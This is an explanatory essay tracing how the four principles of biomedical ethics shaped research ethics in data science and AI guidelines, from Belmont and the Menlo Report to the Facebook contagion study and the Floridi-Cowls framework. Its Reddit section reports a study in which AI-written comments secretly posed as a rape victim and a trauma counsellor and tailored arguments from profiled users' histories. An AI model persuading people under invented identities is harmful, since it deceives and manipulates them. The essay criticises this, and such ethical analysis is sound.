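# How the Principles of Biomedical Ethics Were Adapted for AI and Data Science

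## The four principles of biomedical ethics

Biomedical ethics is the branch of applied ethics that deals with medicine and research on people. Its best-known method, principlism, dates from 1979, when the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. They reasoned from four general principles (respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) instead of from one complete moral theory. Since about 2016, governments, companies and professional bodies have published hundreds of statements of ethical principles for artificial intelligence, many of which are based on those four principles or similar ones.

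### Nuremberg, Tuskegee and the Belmont Report

In December 1946 an American tribunal at Nuremberg began to try twenty-three defendants, most of them doctors, over experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The judges convicted sixteen and sentenced seven to hang, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nuremberg Code Establishes the Principle of Informed Consent*. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's account of the trial, several of the doctors argued that their experiments differed little from those that German and American scientists had run before the war, and they could show that no international law, or even informal statement, separated legal from illegal experiments on people. This worried Andrew Ivy and Leo Alexander, two American doctors who had worked with the prosecution. In April 1947 Alexander submitted a memorandum with six points defining legitimate research.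 In their verdict that August, the judges expanded these into the ten points of the Nuremberg Code. The first point begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential" (reprinted in Shuster 1997, *Fifty Years Later*).

One reason for writing principles down was therefore that, without a written standard, a defendant could argue that he had broken none. But the Nuremberg Code did not stop the Tuskegee syphilis study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed several hundred poor Black men in Alabama to see what untreated syphilis did to them. To avoid interrupting the study, the researchers withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available. Press reports ended the study twenty-five years after the Code was written. Congress responded in July 1974 with the National Research Act, which created a National Commission and charged it,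 among other things, with identifying the basic ethical principles for research on people.

The Commission responded with the Belmont Report (1979), named after the conference centre where the commissioners had met for four days in February 1976. They wanted principles as well as codes because the rules in existing codes often failed to cover complex situations, sometimes conflicted, and were hard to interpret. Broader principles would give people a basis for writing, criticising and interpreting the rules. Tuskegee played a smaller direct part in this than one might expect. In *Tom Beauchamp*, a 2004 oral-history interview for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), Beauchamp, who drafted the report as a member of the Commission's staff, remembered very little discussion of the case itself. He called it "a big red flag that we all knew was there", and doubted that there would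 have been a Commission at all without the civil rights movement. He also remembered asking the staff director what the three principles meant. The director replied that he was not sure, nor was he sure that the Commission knew, and that it was Beauchamp's job to find out.

Beauchamp and the commissioners settled on three principles, each paired with a practice. One of them, respect for persons, requires treating people as autonomous agents, who can deliberate about their goals and act on the result, and protecting those with diminished autonomy, such as young children. Its practice is informed consent. Researchers must disclose enough information, make sure that the subject understands it, and obtain consent without threats or improper rewards.

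The commissioners treated beneficence as an obligation rather than a kindness. They gave it two rules: do not harm, and maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. Applying the principle means assessing risks and benefits, which is largely the job of a research ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) that must approve research on people before it starts.

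Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits, and it requires researchers to select subjects fairly. The Belmont Report gives the example of hospitals in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, where poor ward patients served as research subjects while the improved care went mainly to private patients. The Tuskegee syphilis study was similarly unjust because it used rural Black men as subjects, although the disease also affected other groups.

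All of this applied only to research, which the commissioners defined as activity that aims to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalisable knowledge. Under the report, a doctor's treatment of a patient solely for that patient's good counts as practice and does not need a committee's approval.

### Three principles or four?

Later writers often conflate the Belmont Report's principles with those of Beauchamp and Childress. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum*, for example, describes principlism as "based on the Belmont Report" and treats "autonomy or respect for persons" as a single principle. Belmont listed three principles and included "do not harm" as a rule under beneficence, not as a separate principle of non-maleficence. Conflating the two frameworks easily leads to the common error that Belmont listed four.

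Beauchamp dates the writing of the book to the mid-1970s, roughly when he was working on the report, so the book is not simply an expansion of it. He also disliked part of what he had to draft for the Commission. In the HHS interview he called respect for persons "a kind of mishmash", with considerations of beneficence and non-maleficence mixed into it. He had argued unsuccessfully for keeping them separate, and he and Childress did so in the book.

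| Belmont principle | Practice tied to it | Nearest match in Beauchamp and Childress |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Informed consent | Respect for autonomy, with the protection of vulnerable people moved to beneficence and non-maleficence |
| Beneficence | Assessment of risks and benefits | Beneficence and non-maleficence, as two principles |
| Justice | Fair selection of subjects | Justice |

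The four principles apply to treatment as well as research. Respect for autonomy is the duty to let people make their own informed and uncoerced decisions. Non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm. Beneficence is the duty to do good to others, which includes weighing benefits against risks and costs. Justice is the duty to distribute benefits, burdens and risks fairly. In *Medical ethics* (1994), Raanan Gillon, the British doctor who did much to spread the approach, defends separating beneficence from non-maleficence, even though almost every treatment that helps also carries some risk of harm. He argues that we have a duty not to harm anyone, but no duty to help everyone.

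Two of the four principles are older than the others. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), traces non-maleficence and beneficence through centuries of medical tradition, in which the patient's medical interest determined the doctor's duty and the patient's wishes mattered much less. The English physician Thomas Percival wrote in 1803 that if the truth might kill a patient, the patient's right to it is "suspended, and even annihilated". Autonomy and justice became prominent only in recent decades, as doctors and philosophers began to take patients' rights seriously.

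### One refusal, step by step

A standard teaching case shows how the method is meant to work. A competent adult is bleeding heavily from an ulcer, and a transfusion offers the best chance of saving his life. He refuses it because he is a Jehovah's Witness and believes that accepting blood would deprive him of eternal salvation.

The surgeon begins by asking which principles bear on the case. Respect for autonomy supports honouring the refusal, while beneficence and non-maleficence, at first sight, support the transfusion. Each principle is prima facie, meaning that it binds unless a stronger moral consideration outweighs it in that case. The term comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven such duties: keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not harming others. As Beauchamp explains, such a principle is firmer than a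 rule of thumb but weaker than an absolute requirement. So the surgeon may neither dismiss the refusal as a mere preference nor assume that survival always comes first. Gillon concedes that the four principles include no method for choosing between them when they conflict, which the philosophers Clouser and Gert would treat as a fundamental defect. Principlists use specification and balancing instead of a formula.

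Specification means narrowing a general principle by saying who must do what, when and to whom, until it guides action. Beauchamp took the idea from the philosopher Henry Richardson. In *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics* (2003), he adds that the narrower norm must keep the original's moral commitments. "Respect autonomy" is of little use to a surgeon with a bleeding patient. A more useful norm is "Do not transfuse a competent adult who has freely refused blood, knowing the likely result", because it shows the surgeon what to find out.

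Doctors usually assess a patient's competence by checking whether he can understand the diagnosis and the options, appreciate the risks and benefits, and give reasons for his decision, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Principlism in Biomedical Ethics* (2021) explains. A competent patient may still be under pressure. In *Applying the four principles*, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin (2003) mentions anecdotal evidence that some Jehovah's Witnesses firmly refuse blood in front of their family or a church elder, then accept it when a doctor speaks to them alone. The norm therefore needs a further clause about a private conversation. Beauchamp instead emphasizes that a man who has autonomously chosen the authority of his church has a reasonable basis for refusing. Both points can be right, though it may be very hard for a doctor to tell whether the patient has chosen his church's authority or the church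 is pressuring him.

Beneficence needs specifying too. The papers on refused transfusion in *Ethics in the operating room*, a systematic review, all describe a conflict between beneficence and respect for autonomy. Gillon judges benefit by the patient's own beliefs, an approach Macklin finds compelling given his assumptions. For a patient who believes that a transfusion will deprive him of salvation, it is a greater harm than death. Beneficence then favours withholding the transfusion, as respect for autonomy does, so the two principles don't need to be weighed against each other.

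Shea (2020), in *Forty Years of the Four Principles*, argues that nobody can specify beneficence or non-maleficence without some account of what is good for people, and that Beauchamp and Childress supply none. The case of a patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds supports this argument. One surgeon may judge the patient's good by years of life, and another by salvation as the patient conceives it. Both are specifying beneficence, and the principle does not settle which of them is right.

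Balancing means judging which of two principles weighs more in a particular case when specification has not resolved the conflict between them. Macklin alters the facts to produce such a conflict. The patient now has four children and a wife with no job, and they live in the United States, where the family would lose their health insurance if he died. His life insurance would support them for a year or two at most. If harm to the family counts, beneficence may now favour the transfusion. Macklin still thinks it preferable to honour the refusal, because doctors owe stronger obligations to their patients than to relatives or the community. Balancing differs from a hunch because it requires a reason like this one, which others can examine and dispute. The reason is not a proof, and Macklin grants that doctors who see saving lives as their primary obligation will almost always rank beneficence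 higher.

The answer changes when parents refuse a transfusion for a two-year-old. The child has no beliefs of its own about salvation for a doctor to respect, and Macklin would transfuse. Beauchamp would too, and he holds that overruling the parents is morally required, not merely permitted. For adults, some courts have settled the matter. In 2018 an Italian court convicted a doctor of violent assault for ordering a transfusion that a patient had refused on religious grounds, and rejected a defence of urgent necessity. An appeal court confirmed the ruling in 2020, as Bolcato, Shander and colleagues (2021) recount in *Physician autonomy and patient rights*.

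Beauchamp and Childress hold that the four principles come from the common morality, "the set of universal norms shared by all persons committed to morality", so the surgeon, the patient and the judge all have reason to accept them. The claim covers only people who take morality seriously, so the existence of murderers does not refute it. To justify the principles, Beauchamp and Childress start from the moral convictions in which people have most confidence, such as the wrongness of racial discrimination, and adjust convictions and principles to one another until they cohere. John Rawls called this procedure reflective equilibrium, and it does not require deducing the principles from Kant or Mill. In the transfusion case, the claim of a common morality is plausible as far as it goes, because the Witness and the surgeon both think that harming people is wrong and that an adult's decisions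 deserve respect, though they disagree about what a transfusion does to the soul.

Griffin Trotter, whose essay Shea summarises, accepts that a thin common morality exists but denies that it yields many of the book's norms, which he finds distinctively modern, liberal and popular among Western intellectuals. A textbook chapter, Compost Collective's *Health Care Ethics* (2025), gives an example. In some cultures people make decisions together or leave them to an elder, and a Western ethics committee's demand that each participant sign a consent form may be foreign to them. Such cases challenge particular rules, like individual signed consent, more than the general principle of respecting people's choices. But the particular rules guide conduct, so defending only the general principle is of limited use.

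### Guidelines for AI

An AI ethics guideline is a published, usually non-binding statement of principles for developing or using AI. Such guidelines began to appear in large numbers in about 2016. That December, the engineering association IEEE released the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, and in January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the Asilomar AI Principles. Google announced its own principles in June 2018. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission issued guidelines for "trustworthy" AI, and in May the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its principles. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt (2019) reported at least 84 initiatives and noted that many of their lists resembled the principles of medical ethics. The European group's four principles were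 respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability requires that a system can be understood and that someone answers for how it works, and it is the only one of the four with no obvious counterpart in Beauchamp and Childress.

A resemblance between lists shows that guidelines use the vocabulary of bioethics, whether or not it was borrowed. This shared vocabulary has some value. Mittelstadt credits principlism with giving medicine a common language for identifying ethical problems, and such a language can help software developers too.

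Borrowing the method of reasoning takes far more work than borrowing the principles themselves. Someone has to specify "respect autonomy" in enough detail to settle, for example, whether a bank must tell a loan applicant that software scored her, and whether she may insist on a human decision. Someone also has to decide which principle takes priority when two conflict. Mittelstadt found that AI ethics initiatives had so far produced mostly vague, high-level statements with few specific recommendations.

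Bioethics also has research ethics committees, licensing boards and professional codes, and much of the specifying and balancing happens through them. Mittelstadt observes that high-level principles rarely feature explicitly in clinical decisions; doctors work within institutional policies that already take account of them. The surgeon whose patient refuses blood will probably not consult Beauchamp and Childress, because the hospital has a consent policy and the surgeon knows that a court may treat an unwanted transfusion as battery.

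## Research ethics carried into data science

Computer security researchers often study people they will never meet. For example, a researcher may study a botnet, a network of home computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, by running the criminals' software on her own machine and watching the commands come in. The owners of the infected computers are not her patients or volunteers, and there are hundreds of thousands of them, so she has no practical way to ask their permission. Yet her machine could accidentally infect others, and her published findings may help other criminals as much as they help the owners.

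In *The Menlo Report*, Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012) adapted the Belmont principles to computing research, particularly computer security, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. This is the most direct transfer of biomedical ethics to work with data, because the group kept all three Belmont principles by name and wanted the same research ethics committees to apply them.

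### What the Menlo Report changed

The largest change is in whom the principles protect. An ethics committee traditionally begins by asking whether a project involves human subjects. Dittrich and colleagues propose asking instead whether it could harm anyone. A researcher who probes the software that controls a power station has no human subjects, but a mistake could cut off a city's power. So the researcher first lists everyone with a stake in the work, including network owners, victims of computer crime and criminals who may read the results, and then assesses the risks and benefits for all of them.

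Dittrich and colleagues also accepted that researchers often cannot obtain informed consent. A study of traffic on a major internet link may capture the communications of millions of people whom nobody could identify or contact. US rules already allowed a committee to waive consent if the research posed no more than minimal risk, the waiver did not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the subjects learned about the study afterwards where appropriate. Dittrich and colleagues expected computing researchers to need such waivers frequently. They suggested partial substitutes for consent, such as asking a network provider to agree on its customers' behalf, or letting people have their data destroyed once they learn of the study. However, a provider has its own commercial interests, so its consent is a weak substitute for that of its customers.

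The group thought the fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, was implicit in Belmont's beneficence. It made the principle separate because a single computing project may fall under many laws, the laws of different countries may conflict, and obeying the law may not serve the public interest. The principle requires researchers to find out which laws and contracts apply, to be open about their methods, and to answer for what they do. If they depart from a law because it conflicts with another law or with the public interest, they need an ethically defensible justification and must accept the consequences.

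The privacy group EPIC (2012) objected that such principles are non-binding and unenforceable, and urged the department to follow existing privacy statutes instead. The fourth principle already includes compliance with law, so the two approaches are compatible. But EPIC was right about enforcement, because the principles came with no recommended way to enforce them, and many computing researchers did not think they were doing research on human subjects.

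### Who counts as a human subject

The Common Rule, the regulation that US federal agencies share for research on people, applies mainly to research that those agencies conduct or fund. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains and uses information through intervention or interaction with that person, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information.

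"Intervention" includes changing a person's surroundings for research purposes, so a researcher can intervene without touching or speaking to anyone. "Private" covers behaviour in settings where people can reasonably expect that nobody is recording them, and information they gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay unpublished.

A researcher who downloads a million public posts has no human subjects, because she has not interacted with the people who wrote them and the posts are not private. She also has none if a hospital gives her records after removing everything that could identify a patient, because the information is private but no longer identifiable. The rule also has an exemption for secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose. As HHS explains, the exemption covers even identifiable private information if that information is publicly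 available. Researchers have had to comply with this version of the rule since January 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, criticized a draft of the revised Common Rule that would have excluded research on public datasets from review altogether. The final rule is slightly stricter, since it exempts this research, which means minimal review rather than none. Their main objection still applies, because the rule judges risk by the kind of data and how a researcher obtains it. It gives little weight to what she then does with the data, although data science aims to get new knowledge from existing records.

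Their best example is a set of 173 million New York taxi rides that the city's taxi commission released in 2013. The commission had disguised the drivers' licence numbers so poorly that people soon recovered them, and could then work out a driver's annual income and infer his home address. One researcher showed how to guess which drivers were devout Muslims by looking for those who stopped at prayer times. Another combined the rides with celebrity blogs to follow well-known actors around the city, a harm that came from joining two public sources.

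A second example shows that sending more projects to ethics committees would not be enough to close the gap. In 2016, researchers used geographic profiling, a method for hunting serial criminals, to test a newspaper's claim about who the anonymous artist Banksy is. They compared the locations of his works with the addresses of one man and his wife, and said they had respected the family's privacy by using only public data. They also said an independent ethics board had reviewed the study. If so, the reviewers presumably shared the assumption that public data is harmless.

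Full committee review of every project that touches public data would produce many more disputes like one Metcalf and Crawford describe, over a hospital study in which doctors followed a simple checklist when inserting catheters. The checklist saved about 1,500 lives in eighteen months, yet the team faced penalties for not getting consent from every patient and practitioner. Metcalf and Crawford do not say exactly which projects deserve full review, but they are right that whether data is public is a poor guide to whether a particular use of it will hurt someone.

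### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The most famous case was a Facebook experiment that involved no public data. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the News Feeds of a sample of its users to find out whether emotions spread between people who have no direct contact. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported the results for 689,003 people. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden each time a user viewed the feed, depending on the user's ID number. For two control groups, the software hid a similar proportion of posts at random.

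People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negative ones. The share of positive words in their posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When negative posts were hidden instead, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. Differences this small can be detected only with a very large sample, and word counts are at best an indirect measure of mood.

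"Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks" stated that all users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy, "constituting informed consent for this research". That agreement did not meet the Belmont Report's standard for informed consent, because the users did not know there was a study. An ethics committee might have waived consent, since the risk looked low and advance warning could have changed how people behaved. It would then probably have asked Facebook to tell the users afterwards, which would have taken little effort.

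Assessing risks and benefits is harder. A tiny average effect suggests that most people were not badly affected, but it is little guide to the effect on someone who was already depressed, and the published analysis looked at group averages, not individual harm. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, later conceded that the paper's benefits "may not have justified all of this anxiety" (*Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*). The legal scholar Michelle Meyer, whose view Metcalf and Crawford discuss, defended such experiments, arguing that critics scrutinise the change a company tests but forget to ask whether the existing version is any better. An algorithm also selected the posts in Facebook's ordinary feed, and nobody had measured their effects on mood. This is a good reason to run experiments on news feeds, but not much of a reason to keep them secret from the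 people in them.

On fair selection, choosing people at random spread the burden more evenly than Tuskegee's researchers did. But the only entry condition given in the paper was viewing Facebook in English, and Facebook accepts users from the age of thirteen, so a committee concerned with vulnerable people would have asked about teenagers.

No ethics committee reviewed the project, because Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, decided that its review programme did not cover an experiment Facebook had run for internal purposes. Susan Fiske, who edited the article, told *The Atlantic*, in remarks reproduced by Retraction Watch, that she understood Cornell to have treated the data as a "pre-existing dataset". That is hard to reconcile with the paper's note on contributions, which credits all three authors with designing the research. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma,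 did not retract the paper but published an *Editorial Expression of Concern* in July 2014. He noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but worried that it had not fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

Changing someone's news feed for research clearly meets the definition of an intervention. The rules did not cover these users because of who ran the experiment, which is a different gap in the rules from the one for public data.

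### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI-written comments to answer 1,061 posts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers did not disclose that a machine had written the comments. Unlike with Facebook's experiment twelve years earlier, a university committee saw the research plan in advance, but this made little difference.

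According to their anonymous abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalised one, another model first processed up to a hundred of the poster's past posts and comments and inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third, the team used a model they had trained on comments that had won deltas. The software drafted sixteen replies, a model selected the best, and an account posted it after a delay of about fifteen minutes. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

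| Who wrote the comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% |
| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI, trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

These figures come from 478 posts, because the team discarded those that users later deleted. They are also hard to interpret, since some of the comments relied on invented personal histories. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), written by the forum's volunteer moderators, lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. When a made-up survivor changes someone's mind, the false testimony may have persuaded them rather than the argument.

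The researchers had not asked the posters for consent, yet the instructions to the profiling model stated that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. That can justify waiving consent, but Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, sets further conditions in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk must be low, no other method can be able to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth the waiver. The researchers must also explain themselves to the participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst adds that anyone who experiments within a community needs permission from its authorities,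 as one would ask a school before studying its pupils. Here the authorities were the moderators, who banned undisclosed AI comments and have said that they would have refused.

The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal. Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admits a committee might not have foreseen it. The study also put the forum itself at risk, since the forum depends on members believing they are talking to people. Sara Gilbert of Cornell raised this point in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). An assessment limited to harm to individuals would miss this risk, but the Menlo Report's list of stakeholders would cover it.

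As an alternative to the experiment, the moderators pointed to OpenAI's tests of its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. The Zurich team replied, in effect, that people behave differently when they know they are being observed. Later work gives some support to both positions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and champion debaters in nearly 19,000 conversations and found the AI reliably more persuasive. The basic question could therefore be studied without experimenting on forum members who didn't know about it. But Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that the setting matters a great deal. He assigned some of his 3,160 participants to a chatbot that quietly argued against their views whenever the subject came up. After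 eight weeks their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. Realistic field experiments are therefore useful, and Kalla ran his on a purpose-built chatbot rather than in a community that had banned bots.

The principle of fair selection would also have counted against the design. The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView because its members mark the comments that persuade them, which made the forum convenient to study. The Menlo Report rejects targeting a population for convenience, and here the members and unpaid moderators bore the burdens of a study meant to benefit everyone.

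The university's ethics committee considered the proposal in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the lead researcher left the university that September and began the experiment afterwards. The abstract, however, states that the committee had approved the study. The moderators also say that the team switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

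After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish, but never gave their names because they feared reprisals. The moderators reported that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee promised stricter review and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

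### New committees for AI research

A committee that can only advise depends on researchers being willing to listen. Several institutions have set up AI review bodies that can withhold something researchers need.

Under the Common Rule, a review committee should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks, so a project that could harm society may pass without comment. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review covers those effects by making funding depend on a separate review. Applicants to participating grant programmes describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them, then discuss the plan with a panel from several disciplines. They receive no funds until they have finished, so the panel intervenes while the design is still easy to change. Bernstein and colleagues (2021), who created the scheme, evaluated its first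 year with a large AI grant programme. In their survey, 58% of the researchers felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small (the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 37% to 77%), and researchers' own impressions are weak evidence that a project became safer.

Machine learning conferences can withhold publication. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and in 2021 it replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Reviewers can refer a paper to specialist ethics reviewers. But the experiment is usually over by the time a paper is reviewed, so although a conference can demand a fuller discussion of risks or reject the paper, it cannot give a forum's users the choice they should have had months earlier.

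In China, ethics review is a legal duty under trial measures in force since December 2023. Universities, companies and other organisations must set up a science and technology ethics committee if their AI research involves ethically sensitive matters. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include projects on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, highly autonomous decision systems in settings that affect safety or health, and human-machine systems that strongly influence people's behaviour or emotions. In August 2025 the industry ministry published a draft of more specific measures for AI. The Chinese rules apply to companies, unlike the Common Rule, which did not apply to Facebook in 2012, and the public opinion category might well cover a system like the one on Reddit. However, most of these committees sit inside the organisations whose projects they review,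 so employees may have to delay their own company's product.

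## From four principles to five

Research ethics committees judge one project at a time, and only projects that count as research. Most AI reaches people as a product or a public service, so governments, companies and professional bodies also wanted principles for the technology as a whole. By 2018 they had written many lists of them. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) warned that most of these lists would be redundant if they were alike, and that if they differed, a company could choose whichever it liked best. They turned to medical ethics and argued that the lists came down to Beauchamp and Childress's four principles plus a fifth, explicability.

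### Forty-seven principles under five headings

The framework dates from the year before, when a committee chaired by Luciano Floridi drew up recommendations on AI for the European Commission. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) saw little point in writing another list of principles, so *AI4People* combined those in six existing documents: the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, the second version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a statement by the European Commission's advisory group on ethics, five principles from a House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups. Each document was recent, dealt with society as a whole instead of one industry, and came from a reputable body that represented several kinds of stakeholder. This last condition excluded the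 principles of any single company, such as Google.

Floridi and Cowls counted 47 principles in the six documents. They excluded five Asilomar principles about how to run research and five of the Partnership's eight tenets as too narrow. The remaining 18 Asilomar principles made up more than a third of the total.

Floridi and Cowls put statements about well-being, the common good and preserving the environment for future generations under beneficence. Non-maleficence covered privacy, which five of the six documents mention, along with warnings about misuse, an arms race and AI that improves itself. Autonomy became mainly a question of how much decision-making people hand over to machines, and Floridi and Cowls proposed a "decide-to-delegate" model in which people choose what to hand over and can take it back. Justice covered discrimination, shared prosperity and threats to social insurance.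 They combined the remaining demands, for transparency, intelligibility and accountability, into a fifth principle, explicability. They found 27 of the 30 possible pairings of a document with a principle.

They justify starting from bioethics in one sentence, which says that of all the branches of applied ethics, it most resembles digital ethics in dealing with "new forms of agents, patients, and environments". "Patient" here has its philosophical sense of anyone on the receiving end of an action. The comparison covers only subject matter and leaves open whether software companies resemble hospitals in any way that would make the principles work.

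Floridi and Cowls also ask whether "we" are the patient whom AI treats or the doctor who prescribes it. In a hospital the answer is usually obvious, but with AI the same person can be in both positions. A bank officer who relies on a credit score is in the doctor's position and the applicant is in the patient's, but the officer becomes the patient when she applies for a job and software screens her application. Floridi and Cowls answer that we can be either, depending on the circumstances and on who "we" are. They add that the situation is unequal, because a small fraction of humanity is developing technologies that change the lives of almost everyone else. This inequality is part of their case for a fifth principle, since the people affected need to know how a system works and who is accountable for it.

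The comparison leaves out the developer, who neither prescribes nor receives the treatment. The developer's nearest counterpart in medicine is the drug manufacturer, and Beauchamp and Childress's four principles were never mainly about manufacturers.

### How much the sorting proves

The overlap between the documents, which Floridi and Cowls call "impressive and reassuring", is less impressive because the five principles are broad enough to cover almost any principle for AI. Nearly all such principles concern benefits, harms, people's choices, fairness or explanation. Even a rule that governments should buy AI only from domestic companies could go under beneficence, because it is supposed to benefit the country, or under justice, because it concerns who gets the benefit.

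The apparent agreement also depends on how broad the headings are. The Australian consultant Clarke (2019), in *Principles for AI*, derived fifty headings, instead of five, from thirty sets of principles. Floridi and Cowls find all five of their principles in the Asilomar document, while Clarke finds only eleven of his fifty. Both results can be correct, because the Asilomar document addresses each broad area of concern but omits most of the specific demands that other groups have made.

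Some principles could also go under a different heading. Privacy is the largest item under non-maleficence, but the Asilomar version gives people the right to "access, manage and control the data they generate", which sounds much more like autonomy. If privacy moved there, non-maleficence would lose the concern most widely shared among its documents.

The five headings are a convenient index to the 47 principles and show that the vocabulary of bioethics can be extended to AI, but they do not show that the documents agree. Floridi and Cowls partly concede this when they note that similar terms often mean different things. A better test, which they do not describe, would be to ask several people who had never seen the five headings to group the 47 principles, and check whether they formed the same groups.

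### Other lists adapted from medicine

The idea of applying the four principles to AI predates AI4People. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (February 2017) called for an ethical framework based on beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, together with values from EU law such as dignity and data protection. A charter attached to the resolution contained a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users.

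Clarke reproduces the definitions from a 2016 version. Autonomy is the capacity to make an informed, uncoerced decision about the terms of interaction with robots, which is close to informed consent. Justice means distributing the benefits of robotics fairly, and in particular making care robots affordable. Eight more principles follow, including privacy, accountability and reversibility (the ability to undo a robot's last action). One of the eight, on maximising benefit and minimising harm, is essentially the Belmont Report's beneficence, so the list contains that idea twice. Beneficence and non-maleficence are defined as things robots should do, while most of the later principles are about what engineers and researchers should do. Floridi and Cowls found the same ambiguity in their six documents, and asked whether we should guard against the technology or the people who develop it.

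The European Parliament asked for stricter transparency than most later frameworks did. It wanted developers always to be able to give the reasons for any AI-aided decision that substantially affects someone's life, and to reduce a system's computations to a form that people can understand. Large neural networks do not meet the second requirement.

The European Commission's expert group began with the five AI4People principles. In its draft of December 2018, the group told developers to do good, do no harm, preserve human agency, be fair and operate transparently. It dropped beneficence from the final version of April 2019, leaving four principles, but kept "societal and environmental well-being" among the seven more practical requirements that follow them.

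The final text does not explain the change. A likely reason is that the group derived its principles from fundamental rights, which mostly protect people from being wronged and seldom oblige anyone to do them good. Gillon argued that in medicine we have a duty not to harm anyone but no duty to help everyone, and this applies more strongly to companies. A strict duty of beneficence would count against a harmless video game. Without that duty, however, a harmless system that helps nobody can satisfy all four principles, while a doctor who offered a harmless but useless treatment would be failing her patient.

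Floridi and Cowls nevertheless credit the expert group with all five principles in their table, including beneficence. They cite both the draft and the final version, but only the draft lists beneficence as a principle. Their broad headings therefore hide one of the clearest disagreements between the documents. The remaining resemblance is not independent evidence of convergence either, because Floridi was a member of the expert group, as the article discloses.

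The World Health Organization (WHO) held its first meeting on ethics, big data and AI in 2017, at the University of Miami's bioethics institute (Goodman, Litewka and colleagues, 2023, *Global health and big data*). It did not publish its six principles for AI in health until June 2021. One of them, on well-being, safety and the public interest, keeps beneficence but combines it with non-maleficence, much as the Belmont Report did. The WHO also divided explicability into two principles and added one on responsive and sustainable AI.

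| Biomedical principle | European Parliament, 2017 | Floridi and colleagues, 2018 | EU expert group, 2019 | WHO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | Autonomy | Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy | Autonomy |
| Beneficence | Beneficence | Beneficence | None | Well-being, safety and the public interest |
| Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence | Non-maleficence | Prevention of harm | Well-being, safety and the public interest |
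| Justice | Justice | Justice | Fairness | Inclusiveness and equity |
| No direct counterpart | Transparency and accountability, among others | Explicability | Explicability | Transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; responsiveness and sustainability |

### A review that needed only four

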